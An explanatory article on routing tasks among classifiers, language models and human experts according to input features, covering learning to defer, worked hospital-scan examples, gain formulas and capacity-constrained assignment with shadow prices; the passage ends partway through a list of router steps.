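# Assigning Tasks to Classifiers and Humans: When Input Features Beat Overall Accuracy

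## Assigning by overall accuracy and assigning by input

Task assignment is the problem of deciding which of several candidates, such as image classifiers, language models or human specialists, should answer a question. A hospital may have to choose between a trained classifier and a radiologist to read a scan, and a chat service may have to choose which of a dozen language models should answer a user's question. One way to choose is to measure how often each candidate is right overall and favour the most accurate. The other is to look at the question first and send it to whichever candidate tends to get that kind of question right.

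A small made-up example brings out the difference. Suppose 70% of a hospital's scans are of a common kind and 30% of a rare kind, and suppose the classifier and the human reader have these chances of reading a scan correctly:

| | Common scans (70%) | Rare scans (30%) | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.845 |
| Human | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.835 |

The last column is a weighted average of the other two: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.845 for the classifier, and 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.835 for the human.

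Giving the rare scans to the human and the rest to the classifier produces 600 more correct readings per 10,000 scans than giving them all to the classifier. A manager who sees only the overall accuracies in the last column will give every scan to the classifier. That is the right choice on that information, because the classifier reads 8,450 of the 10,000 scans correctly and the human reads 8,350. But 3,000 of the scans are rare, and the human reads 2,400 of these correctly, while the classifier reads 1,800.

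Measuring the two overall figures more carefully would not have helped. The last column would be the same in a hospital where the classifier was right on 84.5% of both kinds of scan and the human was right on 83.5% of both. In that hospital, giving every scan to the classifier would lose no accuracy.

### The terms

An *agent* is any classifier, language model or person that can take a task and return an answer. The *context* of a task, written x, consists of the input features that are visible before anyone assigns the task. In the scan example, x is either common or rare, and the example works only if somebody can tell which before the scan is read, say from the referral note. The agent may then see much more than the context. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) points out that an agent could use every pixel of an image when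 the context is only a short numerical summary of it.

An agent's *conditional accuracy*, μ(x), is its chance of being right on inputs with context x. Its *overall accuracy* is its share of correct answers across all inputs, or the average of μ(x) weighted by how often each context occurs. (Wu and colleagues, like much of the technical literature, call this marginal accuracy.) Overall accuracy depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the agent. Both measures treat all mistakes alike, so a missed tumour counts the same as a false alarm. The same definitions could use other scores, but most work on the subject scores answers only as right or wrong.

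*Contextual assignment* means choosing the agent for each input based on the input's context. The rule or trained model that chooses is a *router*. If the conditional accuracies were known and every agent had unlimited time, the best router would give each input to the agent with the highest μ(x). Real routers have to use estimates of μ(x), which is much of what makes routing difficult.

Two language models that Wu and colleagues tested show the same pattern as the scan readers, with a much wider overall gap. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, LLaMa-13B answered 47% of the questions correctly and Cohere Small 32%. Yet Cohere Small did better on college chemistry, while LLaMa-13B did better on US foreign policy. The context was a single number computed from the wording of each question, so even very crude information about the input was enough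 to distinguish the two models' strengths. Both models are weak by present standards, and guessing would score 25% on four-option questions. The example therefore shows that a model with lower overall accuracy can be better on some inputs, but it isn't a reason to deploy this pair.

### Two baselines

Whether contextual assignment helps depends on what it is compared with. Two comparisons are common, and the same router can look much better in one than in the other.

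The *best fixed agent* is the agent with the highest overall accuracy, and it does every task. In the hospital, this is the classifier, with an accuracy of 0.845. A *random split* assigns tasks at random in fixed proportions, regardless of their inputs. If agent a receives a share αₐ of the tasks and has overall accuracy μₐ, the expected accuracy of the split is the sum of αₐμₐ over the agents. If the classifier gets 90% of the scans and the human gets 10%, the expected accuracy is 0.9 × 0.845 + 0.1 × 0.835 = 0.844.

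A random split can never beat the best fixed agent, because its accuracy is a weighted average of the agents' overall accuracies. It is therefore an easier baseline to beat, especially when the agents' accuracies are far apart. Splitting the exam questions evenly at random between the two language models would score about 39.5%. A router that reached 45% could truthfully be advertised as a gain of 5.5 points over the random split, but sending every question to LLaMa-13B would have scored 47% without a router.

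The random split is still the fair comparison in some settings. Wu and colleagues use it because each agent in their problem must take a set share of the work, as when a hospital or company has a policy of sending 90% of tasks to a model and 10% to a human expert. Such a policy rules out giving every task to the best fixed agent. Without one, a sensible manager would otherwise do exactly that, so a router improves accuracy only if it beats that agent.

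Some researchers now compare routers separately with a random choice of model and with the best single model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *LLMRouterBench*, a test suite covering 33 language models and 21 datasets. They pick the best model from the test results, which makes it slightly harder to beat than a model chosen in advance. The choice of baseline mattered a good deal, because several recent routers, including the commercial service OpenRouter, did not outperform the best single model.

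Gains in accuracy also need a stated unit. Sending each kind of scan to its better reader raises the hospital's accuracy from 0.845 to 0.905. Li and colleagues report relative gains, so they would report this as 7.1%, while other papers would report it as six percentage points.

### One answer or several

In assignment, one agent answers each input and that answer stands. In *combination*, several agents answer the same input and a rule merges their answers, for instance by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities. People often discuss the two together because both start from a pool of imperfect agents. But voting helps when the agents' mistakes are more or less independent, so that the majority can outvote an agent that is wrong, while assignment helps when one can tell in advance which agents are strong on which inputs. Combination also requires every agent to answer every input,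 which is expensive when one of them is a radiologist. With only two agents, every disagreement is a tie, so a plain vote can't resolve it.

Giacinto, Roli and Fumera (2000), in *Selection of Classifiers Based on Multiple Classifier Behaviour*, put the two approaches side by side. They trained five quite different classifiers on each of three datasets: French phonemes, satellite images and photographs of textures. For each new input their selection method recorded the five answers, looked up the training examples on which the classifiers had given that same pattern of answers, and went with the classifier that had been most accurate on those examples. They compared it with a majority vote, with the best single classifier, and with an "oracle", an imaginary selector that is right whenever any of the five is. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

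| Dataset | Best single classifier | Majority vote | Selection | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonemes | 87.77 | 89.20 | 90.55 | 97.30 |
| Satellite images | 87.59 | 89.32 | 88.94 | 95.85 |
| Textures | 99.04 | 99.22 | 99.28 | 99.93 |

Selection beat the best single classifier on all three datasets, but the comparison with the vote is much less clear. Each figure averages two trials, run on the two halves of the data in turn. Selection beat the vote in both trials on the phonemes, but won one and lost one on the satellite images and on the textures. Giacinto and colleagues thought it reasonable that the vote did well, because they had picked very different classifiers, whose errors were likely to be close to independent.

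Their method is also a borderline case. As in assignment, the final answer comes from one classifier, but all five have to run before the selector can choose, so the method saves no work. The choice is also not contextual in the sense defined above, because it relies on answers that do not exist until the classifiers have done the task.

*Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) describes a system that assigns inputs but can also combine answers. The system uses the input to pick a committee, which may contain the classifier, one or more human experts, or both. Picking a committee of one is plain assignment, but if the committee is larger, the system merges its members' answers.

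### Passing on the hard cases

*Abstention* is also similar to contextual assignment. A classifier answers when it is confident and otherwise passes the input on, usually to a person. In the scan example, the two methods would agree if the classifier's confidence tracked its accuracy, because it would keep the common scans and pass on the rare ones. But abstention doesn't take into account who receives the input.

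Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, illustrate the point with skin cancer. A classifier learns that it is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, so it passes these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the patient would have been better off with the classifier's uncertain answer. The same thing happens in the hospital example if the human's accuracy on rare scans drops from 0.80 to 0.50 and nothing else changes. The classifier is as uncertain about the rare scans as before and still passes them on, but the hospital's accuracy is now 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.815, below the 0.845 that the classifier would reach alone.

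In the standard form of abstention, the system incurs a loss of one unit for each mistake and a fixed penalty γ for each case it passes on. The best policy is to pass whenever the classifier's chance of error, 1 − μ₁(x), is greater than γ. Madras and colleagues replace the fixed penalty with the loss that the next decision-maker would incur on that case. With simple right-or-wrong scoring, the best policy is to pass whenever 1 − μ₁(x) is greater than 1 − μ₂(x), that is, whenever the human is more likely to be right. They call training a system on this basis *learning to defer*, and they prove that abstention with a fixed penalty is the special case in which the decision-maker's loss is the same on every input, which is rarely true of real experts. Keswani and colleagues also criticize fixed penalties for ignoring whether the person who receives the case has the relevant knowledge.

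### From algorithm selection to language-model routing

Rice (1975) posed the general question for algorithms in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, a Purdue University technical report published the next year in *Advances in Computers, Volume 15* (1976). He asked which of several algorithms that can solve a problem will do best on a particular instance of it. Contextual assignment is the same question with agents in place of algorithms and inputs in place of instances. Practical methods for choosing instance by instance came decades later.

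By the late 1990s, researchers in pattern recognition routinely combined the outputs of several classifiers. A few had begun to suggest picking one classifier for each input instead, based on experiments and informal argument. Giacinto and Roli (2000) supplied a theory in *Dynamic Classifier Selection*, showing that, under some assumptions, selecting among classifiers can yield the optimal Bayes classifier even if none of them is optimal. The optimal Bayes classifier has the lowest error rate that the available features allow. Intuitively, a classifier's weakness on some region of inputs does no harm if another classifier handles those inputs.

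Learning to defer added people to the pool of decision-makers. The classifier and the rule for passing cases on had to suit a human whom the designer could not retrain and who might know things the classifier did not, such as the results of further tests. Records of real decisions were hard to obtain, so Madras and colleagues simulated their experts. One simulated expert, similar to the human in the scan example, was less accurate overall than the classifier and erratic on certain subgroups. They report that deferring still improved the accuracy or the fairness of the whole system, though simulated experts are weaker evidence than real ones.

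Work on routing between language models began in 2023. Many early methods had every candidate model write an answer and then scored the answers, which takes a great deal of computation as the pool grows. Most later routers predict the best model beforehand and run only that one. *RouterEval* (2025) calls these two approaches non-predictive and predictive routing. Shnitzer, Ou and colleagues (2023) described an early predictive router in *Large Language Model Routing with Benchmark Datasets*. For each of 18 open models, they used existing benchmark results to train a simple predictor of whether the model would get a given input right. They then averaged each model's predictions over all the inputs of a new task and chose one model for the whole task, which is coarser than choosing for each input.

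The baseline used the best single model, Llama 2 70B, for every dataset and averaged 0.688 across 29 datasets. Of the three practical scoring rules for choosing a model, the best averaged 0.694, while the other two fell below the baseline at 0.662 and 0.676. Choosing the best model for each dataset in hindsight would have averaged 0.773. The models therefore did have different strengths, but the best rule improved on the baseline by only 0.006 out of a possible 0.085.

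Li and colleagues recount that much of the later work addresses cost as well as accuracy, sending easy queries to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. By 2025, routing had reached consumer products. OpenAI built a real-time router into GPT-5, and Hugging Face did the same in its chat service, HuggingChat Omni.

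## When assignment by input wins, and by how much

In the scan example, giving each kind of scan to the reader who was more accurate on it raised the hospital's accuracy from 0.845 to 0.905. Wu and colleagues work out in general when such a gain exists and how large it is. In the simplest case, there are two agents, each can take any amount of work, and the assigner knows their conditional accuracies.

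### The best rule for two agents

Suppose a rule gives an input with context x to agent 1 with probability q(x), and otherwise to agent 2. The chance of a right answer on that input is then

q(x)μ₁(x) + (1 − q(x))μ₂(x).

This is a weighted average of the two conditional accuracies, so it can't exceed the larger one, and it equals that one when all the weight is on the better agent. The rule's choice for rare scans doesn't affect its accuracy on common ones, so the best choice can be made separately for each context. The best rule therefore gives every input to the agent with the higher μ(x). Its overall accuracy is E[max(μ₁(x), μ₂(x))], where E is the average over all inputs.

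The rest of the argument is easier in terms of the accuracy gap, Δ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₂(x). With the classifier as agent 1 and the human as agent 2, Δ is +0.10 on common scans and −0.20 on rare ones. The contexts where Δ is positive are agent 1's advantage region, and those where it is negative are agent 2's. (Wu and colleagues call these disagreement regions, although two agents can give different answers to an input on which they are equally likely to be right.)

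Now compare the best rule with giving everything to agent 1. The two differ only in agent 2's advantage region, where the best rule switches to agent 2 and gains −Δ(x) on each input. So

gain over agent 1 = P(Δ < 0) × the average of −Δ(x) where Δ(x) < 0.

In the hospital, this gain is 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06. The gain over agent 2 has the same form with the roles reversed, 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07. Adding it to the human's accuracy of 0.835 gives the same 0.905.

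The best rule beats both agents exactly when both products are above zero. That requires Δ to be positive on some contexts and negative on others, with each set having positive probability. This condition is easy to meet, but the gain can be tiny. If agent 2 is better on 1% of inputs by half a percentage point, the condition holds and the gain is 0.00005. The gain depends equally on how often an agent is better and by how much, so an agent that is 50 points better on 1% of inputs adds as much as one that is 1 point better on half of them.

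### The gain over the best fixed agent

A second formula gives the gain over whichever agent is better overall. It starts from the fact that the larger of two numbers is their midpoint plus half the distance between them:

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2.

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Router*, use this identity to prove a result about routing between coding models. Applying it to the two conditional accuracies in each context, and then averaging over contexts, gives the accuracy of the best rule:

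E[max(μ₁(x), μ₂(x))] = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2 + E|Δ|/2.

Here μ₁ and μ₂ without the x are the overall accuracies. Their difference is EΔ, the average accuracy gap, so the same identity gives the accuracy of the best fixed agent:

max(μ₁, μ₂) = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2 + |EΔ|/2.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

gain over the best fixed agent = (E|Δ| − |EΔ|)/2.

The first term, E|Δ|, is the average size of the gap, whoever is ahead. In the hospital it is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.13. The second term, |EΔ|, is the difference in overall accuracy, in which leads in opposite directions cancel. Here it is 0.07 − 0.06 = 0.01. Half of 0.13 − 0.01 is 0.06, as before. The formula halves the difference because the human's lead of 0.06 adds to the first term and reduces the second, so it is counted twice. The gain over the best fixed agent equals the smaller of the two products above, 0.06 and 0.07.

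For a given E|Δ|, assigning by input gains the most when the two agents have the same overall accuracy. If E|Δ| is 0.13, the gain is 0.065 when they tie, 0.04 when their overall accuracies differ by 0.05, and zero when they differ by 0.13. So even when a manager has two equally accurate agents, it can matter which one gets each input. Two copies of the same classifier also tie, but their E|Δ| is zero, so assigning by input gains nothing.

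### Dominance, and what a weak agent can add

If one agent is at least as accurate as the other in every context, no leads cancel, so E|Δ| equals |EΔ| and the gain is zero. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) prove a broader version in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*. They divide the inputs into kinds and consider any system that combines a human and an algorithm and whose average loss on each kind lies between the two agents' own losses. No such system can beat both agents if one agent's loss is no higher than the other's on every kind. This includes the case where neither agent's accuracy varies with the input.

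Donahue and colleagues show that if a system of this type beats both agents, it cannot improve on the human for every kind of input, because the algorithm would then have to dominate the human by being better on every kind. If the hospital had previously used only the human, the whole gain of 0.07 would come from common scans, and patients with rare scans would be no better off.

Dominance is a much stronger condition than being worse overall. Suppose the human's accuracy on common scans falls from 0.85 to 0.55. The human's overall accuracy drops to 0.625, which is 22 points below the classifier's. The gain over the classifier is still 0.06, because the best rule already assigned every common scan to the classifier. In the second formula, E|Δ| rises to 0.34 and |EΔ| to 0.22, and half their difference is again 0.06.

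Assignment by input can also win when both agents find the same inputs harder. Both of the hospital's readers are less accurate on rare scans, but the classifier's accuracy falls by 35 points and the human's by only 5, so the classifier is better on common scans and the human is better on rare ones. Donahue and colleagues make the same point with their own example. They find it reassuring because some inputs, such as low-resolution images, are harder for everybody.

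Son and colleagues report a practical case with coding models, in which a cheap model works on a software problem for three turns and a trained predictor then estimates whether it will succeed. If the predicted chance of success falls below a cut-off, a stronger model starts the problem over. They paired Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5 mini and with DeepSeek-V3.2, both of which solve fewer problems overall. At some cut-offs, each pair solved slightly more problems than Gemini 3 Pro did alone, because the cheap model could solve some that the strong one could not. The evidence is thin, since the advantage appears only over a narrow range of cut-offs and Son and colleagues identified it from the test results, so someone choosing the cut-off in advance might miss it.

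### More than two agents

With any number of agents, the best rule still gives each input to the agent with the highest μₐ(x). Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) state this for one classifier and a team of experts in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. The gain over the best fixed agent is E[maxₐ μₐ(x)] − maxₐ μₐ, which is positive exactly when some other agent beats the best fixed agent on a set of inputs with positive probability.

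Something can happen with three agents that is impossible with two. Suppose the hospital hires a generalist:

| | Common scans (70%) | Rare scans (30%) | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.845 |
| Human | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.835 |
| Generalist | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.855 |

The generalist is now the best fixed agent, but the best rule would give it no scans, because the classifier is better on common scans and the first human is better on rare ones. Hiring the generalist therefore leaves the best rule's accuracy at 0.905, and the rule's gain over the best fixed agent falls from 0.06 to 0.05. Suppose the hospital instead hires a specialist who scores 0.70 on common scans and 0.90 on rare ones. The specialist has the lowest overall accuracy of the three, at 0.76, but assigning the rare scans to the specialist raises the best rule's accuracy to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.935.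 Overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to which candidate will improve a pool.

*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) proposes a quick check for pools of AI agents, using logs that an operator already has, with tasks sorted by the skill they need. To pass, a pool must meet three requirements: using the best agent for each skill beats using the single best agent by at least 0.03, a perfect choice of agent for each task beats the single best agent by at least 0.05, and different agents are best at different skills. The last requirement is the sign-change condition for a whole pool, and the two cut-offs screen out pools that meet it by a margin too small to be worth acting on.

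### Knowing who is better where

The derivation assumes that the assigner knows μ₁(x) and μ₂(x), but a real router sometimes picks the wrong agent. If the hospital's router picked the better reader for each scan with probability q, its gain over the classifier would be 0.06q − 0.07(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above about 0.54. Under the general condition that Donahue and colleagues give for imperfect rules, the human's share of the work must rise enough with the human's advantage to offset the human's lower overall accuracy.

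*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that going with the most confident agent on each case can backfire, even when every agent's confidence is *calibrated*. An agent is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the cases it rates as 90% likely to be positive are positive.

In an invented example, two doctors each examine 100 patients on each of two wards and estimate the chance that a patient is ill. On the first ward, Doctor A gives every patient a 90% chance, and 90 of them are ill. Doctor B gives ten patients a 20% chance, and two of them are ill. Doctor B gives the other 90 about a 98% chance, and 88 of them are ill. On the second ward, the doctors swap roles. Both doctors are calibrated, and each correctly diagnoses 186 of the 200 patients, or 93%.

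The two doctors disagree about ten patients on each ward. On the first ward, Doctor A is 90% sure that each of these ten is ill, and Doctor B is 80% sure that each is well. Doctor A is more confident but is wrong about eight of them. Following the more confident doctor on both wards gives 180 right answers, or 90%, which is worse than either doctor alone. Assigning the first ward to Doctor B and the second to Doctor A gives 192, or 96%.

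The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the agents' stated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. If such a rule is guaranteed never to do worse than the least accurate agent, it must always follow the same agent, except where another agent is completely certain. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee needs more information, such as data on how the agents' predictions and the true outcomes are related. For contextual assignment, it is enough to know how often each doctor is right on each ward, and the doctors need not have seen the same patients. Alves and colleagues, for example, train their system on records in which only one expert has judged each case.

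### Mistakes that cost different amounts

So far all mistakes have counted the same. If they don't, the more accurate agent may not be the better choice. Suppose the errors on 100 rare scans, 20 of which show a tumour, break down like this:

| | False alarms | Missed tumours | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Human | 10 | 10 | 20 |

On the rare scans, the human makes half as many errors as the classifier but misses five times as many tumours. If a missed tumour counts as k false alarms, the classifier's errors total 38 + 2k and the human's total 10 + 10k. When k is above 3.5, the classifier has the lower total and should get the rare scans, although it is wrong twice as often. If its weighted total is also lower on the common scans, it should get every scan, and contextual assignment no longer gives a gain. Different weights can just as easily create a gain where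 accuracy alone shows none.

Real cost ratios can be well above 3.5. Alves and colleagues studied bank account applications, using synthetic data based on real applications. They set the cost of rejecting an honest applicant at 0.057 of the cost of accepting a fraudulent one, so a missed fraud is about 17 times as bad as a false alarm. Only 1.1% of the applications are fraudulent, so a system that accepted everybody would be 98.9% accurate. They weight each training case by the cost of misclassifying it, so that the estimates used to assign cases reflect cost instead of the error rate.

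Agents can also differ in what they charge. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) gives each expert its own cost per mistake and fee per case. Son and colleagues use a similar rule for language models, converting each model's price into units of success probability and subtracting it. With two agents and equal costs for mistakes, the boundary moves from Δ(x) = 0 to the point where Δ(x) equals the difference in fees. If a human reading costs as much as 0.05 of a correct answer and a classifier reading is free, the human still gets the rare scans, but the gain on each falls from 0.20 to 0.15 and the overall gain from 0.06 to 0.045. If the fee is above 0.20, the human gets nothing. Both gain formulas still hold in all these cases when the gap in net value replaces the gap in accuracy.

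### When several agents may answer

The best assignment rule is optimal only among rules that use one agent's answer for each task. Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* that choosing a single expert can never beat the best individual in a given context, while combining several experts' advice can. If three humans each read rare scans with an accuracy of 0.80 and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, while assigning each scan to one of them can't do better than 80%.

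*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) separates these two sources of improvement for groups of agents whose answers are blended with varying weights. Such a group beats its best member if the gains from specialization and from blending different answers add up to more than the loss from weighting the agents badly. Assigning each task to one agent removes the gain from blending, so the gain from specialization alone must exceed the loss from the router's mistakes.

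In many hospitals a clinician sees the AI's answer and then makes the final decision. This can be thought of as assigning the case to the human or the AI after both have answered. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, by Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), works out when the final decisions beat both agents, assuming that nobody overturns an answer on which the two agree. When they disagree, each agent must be right more often than not in the cases where its answer is chosen.

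In three of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, clinicians' final decisions were more accurate than both their first answers and the AI's. In the other four, the AI was more accurate overall, and clinicians who overruled it were wrong more often than right. For example, radiologists reading knee MRI scans kept their own answer 440 times when the AI disagreed, and they were right 202 times. Their final accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.80 for the AI alone. They caught many of the AI's errors but couldn't distinguish those cases well enough from the ones it got right.

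### Accuracy that depends on the assignment

The first step of the derivation was to choose the best agent for each context separately, assuming that the choice for one context doesn't affect the others. That assumption is reasonable for a fixed classifier, but people may do better or worse depending on how many cases they get, which cases those are, and what they know about why they got them.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested how the mix of classes people receive affects their accuracy. Systems that pass on hard cases tend to pass on a lopsided set. On chest X-rays, three such systems, set to pass on about a tenth of all cases, passed on between 38% and 48% of those in the rarer class. In an experiment, 226 people each sorted 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth. Those who received a very lopsided set were less accurate on its more common class,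 whichever class that was. They probably expected a more even mix and began to doubt their correct answers, according to a follow-up analysis. This may be a problem for the hospital, because the best rule there sends the human only rare scans.

The number of cases may matter too. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) model a person whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines with each case after that. In one of their settings, it starts at 0.90, peaks at 1.00 and falls towards 0.70. The best agent for an input therefore depends on how many inputs the person has already handled, so the choices can't be made one context at a time. Zhang and colleagues simulated these curves but based their shape on psychological research into fatigue.

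People can also judge a case more accurately when they know that an AI has deferred it to them. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether wildlife-camera photographs contained an animal. An AI system had deferred all of the photographs. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they were told nothing about the AI, and 61.9% when they were told that it had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because they inferred that the photographs were difficult. Showing people the AI's prediction lowered their accuracy, mainly because they followed it when it was wrong.

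In the hospital, each point of accuracy the human loses on rare scans lowers overall accuracy by 0.3 of a point, so a change the size of the one Bondi and colleagues measured would move the six-point gain by about one point. The gain would disappear only if the human's accuracy on rare scans fell from 0.80 to 0.60. Where the original gap between the agents is only a few points, a change the size of the measured one could determine which agent should get the work.

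## Limits on how much each agent can handle

The best rule so far gives each input to the agent most likely to get it right, regardless of how much work each agent gets. But a radiologist can read only a limited number of scans in a day, and a hospital may want people to keep some of the work for safety or job satisfaction. Wu and colleagues therefore study a problem in which each agent a must take a set share αₐ of the tasks over the long run, with the shares adding up to one.

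Suppose the hospital limits the classifier to half of the scans, so the human reads the other half. The classifier can no longer read all the common scans, which make up 70% of the total. Accuracy is highest when the classifier reads only common scans and the human reads the remaining common scans (20% of the total) and all the rare ones (30%). The hospital's accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.885. An even random split would give 0.84.

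Other shares give these results:

| Classifier's share | Random split | Best assignment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.838 | 0.865 | 0.027 |
| 50% | 0.840 | 0.885 | 0.045 |
| 70% | 0.842 | 0.905 | 0.063 |
| 90% | 0.844 | 0.865 | 0.021 |

The hospital reaches the 0.905 it could get without limits only if the classifier reads exactly 70% of the scans. Below that share, the human has to read some common scans, and above it, the classifier has to read some rare ones. In general, let p₁ be the share of inputs on which agent 1 is better and p₂ the share on which agent 2 is better. Wu and colleagues show that the best rule can give every input on which the agents differ to the better agent when agent 1's share lies between p₁ and 1 − p₂. In the hospital, both bounds are 70%. If the two readers were equally accurate on a tenth of the scans, either could read those, and the range would be ten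 percentage points wide.

### A price for each agent's time

The best assignment is harder to see with more agents and more kinds of input, but Wu and colleagues prove that it always has a simple form. Let qₐ(x) be the probability that a rule assigns an input with context x to agent a. The rule's accuracy is E[Σₐ qₐ(x)μₐ(x)], and it meets the required shares if qₐ(x) averages αₐ for every agent a.

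Now pick any number λₐ for each agent. Subtracting λₐ from the agent's accuracy on every input it receives lowers the total by λₐαₐ, so adding λₐαₐ back leaves the total unchanged:

accuracy = E[Σₐ qₐ(x)(μₐ(x) − λₐ)] + Σₐ λₐαₐ.

The last sum is the same for every rule that gives each agent its share. The first term is largest when each input goes to the agent with the highest μₐ(x) − λₐ. So if some set of λs makes this rule give every agent exactly its share, no other rule with the same shares can be more accurate. Such λs exist by the theorem. When there are only a few contexts, as in the hospital, the rule also has to break some ties at random.

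Each λₐ is what economists call a *shadow price*, a value placed on an agent's scarce time that nobody actually pays. With an even split, the classifier's λₐ is 0.10 higher than the human's. On common scans, the classifier's adjusted score is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, the same as the human's, so the hospital can send five in seven of them to the classifier and the rest to the human. On rare scans, the human scores higher, 0.80 to 0.50. The 0.10 difference is also the gain in accuracy for each extra scan the classifier is allowed to read, so if it could read one more scan in every hundred, overall accuracy would rise by 0.001.

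Limits can also make an otherwise unused agent useful. The best rule without limits assigned no scans to the generalist, who scores 0.90 on common scans and 0.75 on rare ones. Suppose the classifier takes 40% of the scans, the first human 20% and the generalist 40%. The rule can produce these shares by subtracting 0.05 from the accuracies of the classifier and the first human, and nothing from the generalist's, before comparing them. The classifier then reads only common scans, the first human reads only rare ones, and the generalist reads the rest of both. Accuracy is 0.885, compared with 0.847 for a random split in the same proportions.

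### Comparative advantage

With two agents, the rule assigns an input to agent 1 when Δ(x) is greater than λ₁ − λ₂, so agent 1 gets the inputs with the largest Δ(x) until its share is full. Only the ranking of Δ(x) across inputs matters, not its sign. Economists call this *comparative advantage*. A country can gain by specialising in the goods it is relatively best at making, even if another country makes everything more cheaply.

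Suppose the hospital upgrades its classifier to 0.96 on common scans and 0.95 on rare ones. It now beats the human on both, so it should read everything if it has the capacity. If it can read only half the scans, it should read all the rare ones first, because its lead over the human is 0.15 on rare scans and 0.11 on common ones. That gives an accuracy of 0.902, compared with 0.896 for a random split. Giving the classifier only common scans, which it reads more accurately than rare ones, would give 0.890, worse than the random split.

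A short calculation shows where the gain comes from. If agent 1's share is α, then

gain over a random split = α(1 − α) × (average Δ on agent 1's inputs − average Δ on agent 2's inputs).

When the original hospital splits its scans evenly, Δ averages 0.10 on the classifier's scans and −0.08 on the human's, so the gain is 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.045, as before. When each agent gets some of the work, the best rule beats a random split exactly when Δ(x) varies, even if one agent dominates.

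The gain is positive only if the gap between the agents' accuracies changes with the context, so Wu and colleagues are too loose when they write that it is positive whenever the agents' accuracy depends on the context. Suppose the classifier scores 0.95 on common scans and 0.70 on rare ones, and the human scores 0.85 and 0.60. Both are much less accurate on rare scans, but the classifier leads by 0.10 on each kind. The hospital's accuracy is therefore 0.825 whichever half of the scans the classifier reads.

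### Fixed shares, upper limits and money

A fixed share is stricter than an upper limit. If the original hospital allows the human to read up to half of the scans, the best rule gives the human only the 30% that are rare, and accuracy is 0.905. If the human must read half, accuracy is 0.885. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves the two-agent result for an upper limit on the human's share. Its rule ranks inputs by the model's expected loss minus the human's and gives the human those above a threshold. The threshold is never negative, so the human never gets an input on which the model is expected to do better. With fixed shares the threshold can be negative, as it is here when the human must read half.

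*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) applied the same ranking to photographs of the retina, which were used to decide whether a patient with diabetes needed to see an eye specialist. Doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%, while the best division of the photographs between them lowered the error to about 3.5%. Part of that gain comes from having several doctors vote on the same photograph. Raghu and colleagues held the total number of doctors' readings fixed, so each photograph that went to the algorithm freed a reading for one of the others.

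If the limit is on average spending instead, and agent a charges cₐ per task, the same derivation gives a rule that picks the agent with the largest μₐ(x) − λcₐ. This rule needs only one multiplier, λ, whereas fixed shares need a separate one for each agent. Under a spending limit, a cheap agent that is accurate everywhere can take every task. If the upgraded classifier were cheap, it would read all the scans and reach 0.957, compared with 0.902 under the even split.

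Limiting average spending is a simplification. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) considers a developer with $100 a month for calls to language models, whose service stops once actual spending exceeds that limit. Response lengths are hard to predict and occasionally extreme, so a single expensive call can end the service for every later task. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) sets shared budgets for computation, delay and memory, and uses shadow prices to steer queries away from congested resources.

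### Keeping to the shares as tasks arrive

The right prices depend on how accurate each agent is in each context and how often each context occurs, which a router seldom knows at the start. Wu and colleagues avoid calculating them by keeping a running counter Qₐ for each agent, which they call a virtual queue. No task waits in it. The counter tracks how far the agent has run ahead of its share. All counters start at zero, and the router handles each task as follows:

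1. It observes the context and estimates each agent's conditional accuracy.
2. It subtracts ηQₐ from each agent's estimate and gives the task to the agent with the highest result.
3. It adds 1 − αₐ to the chosen agent's counter and subtracts αₐ from each of the others, resetting any negative counter to zero.
4. It learns whether the answer was right and updates its estimate for that agent.

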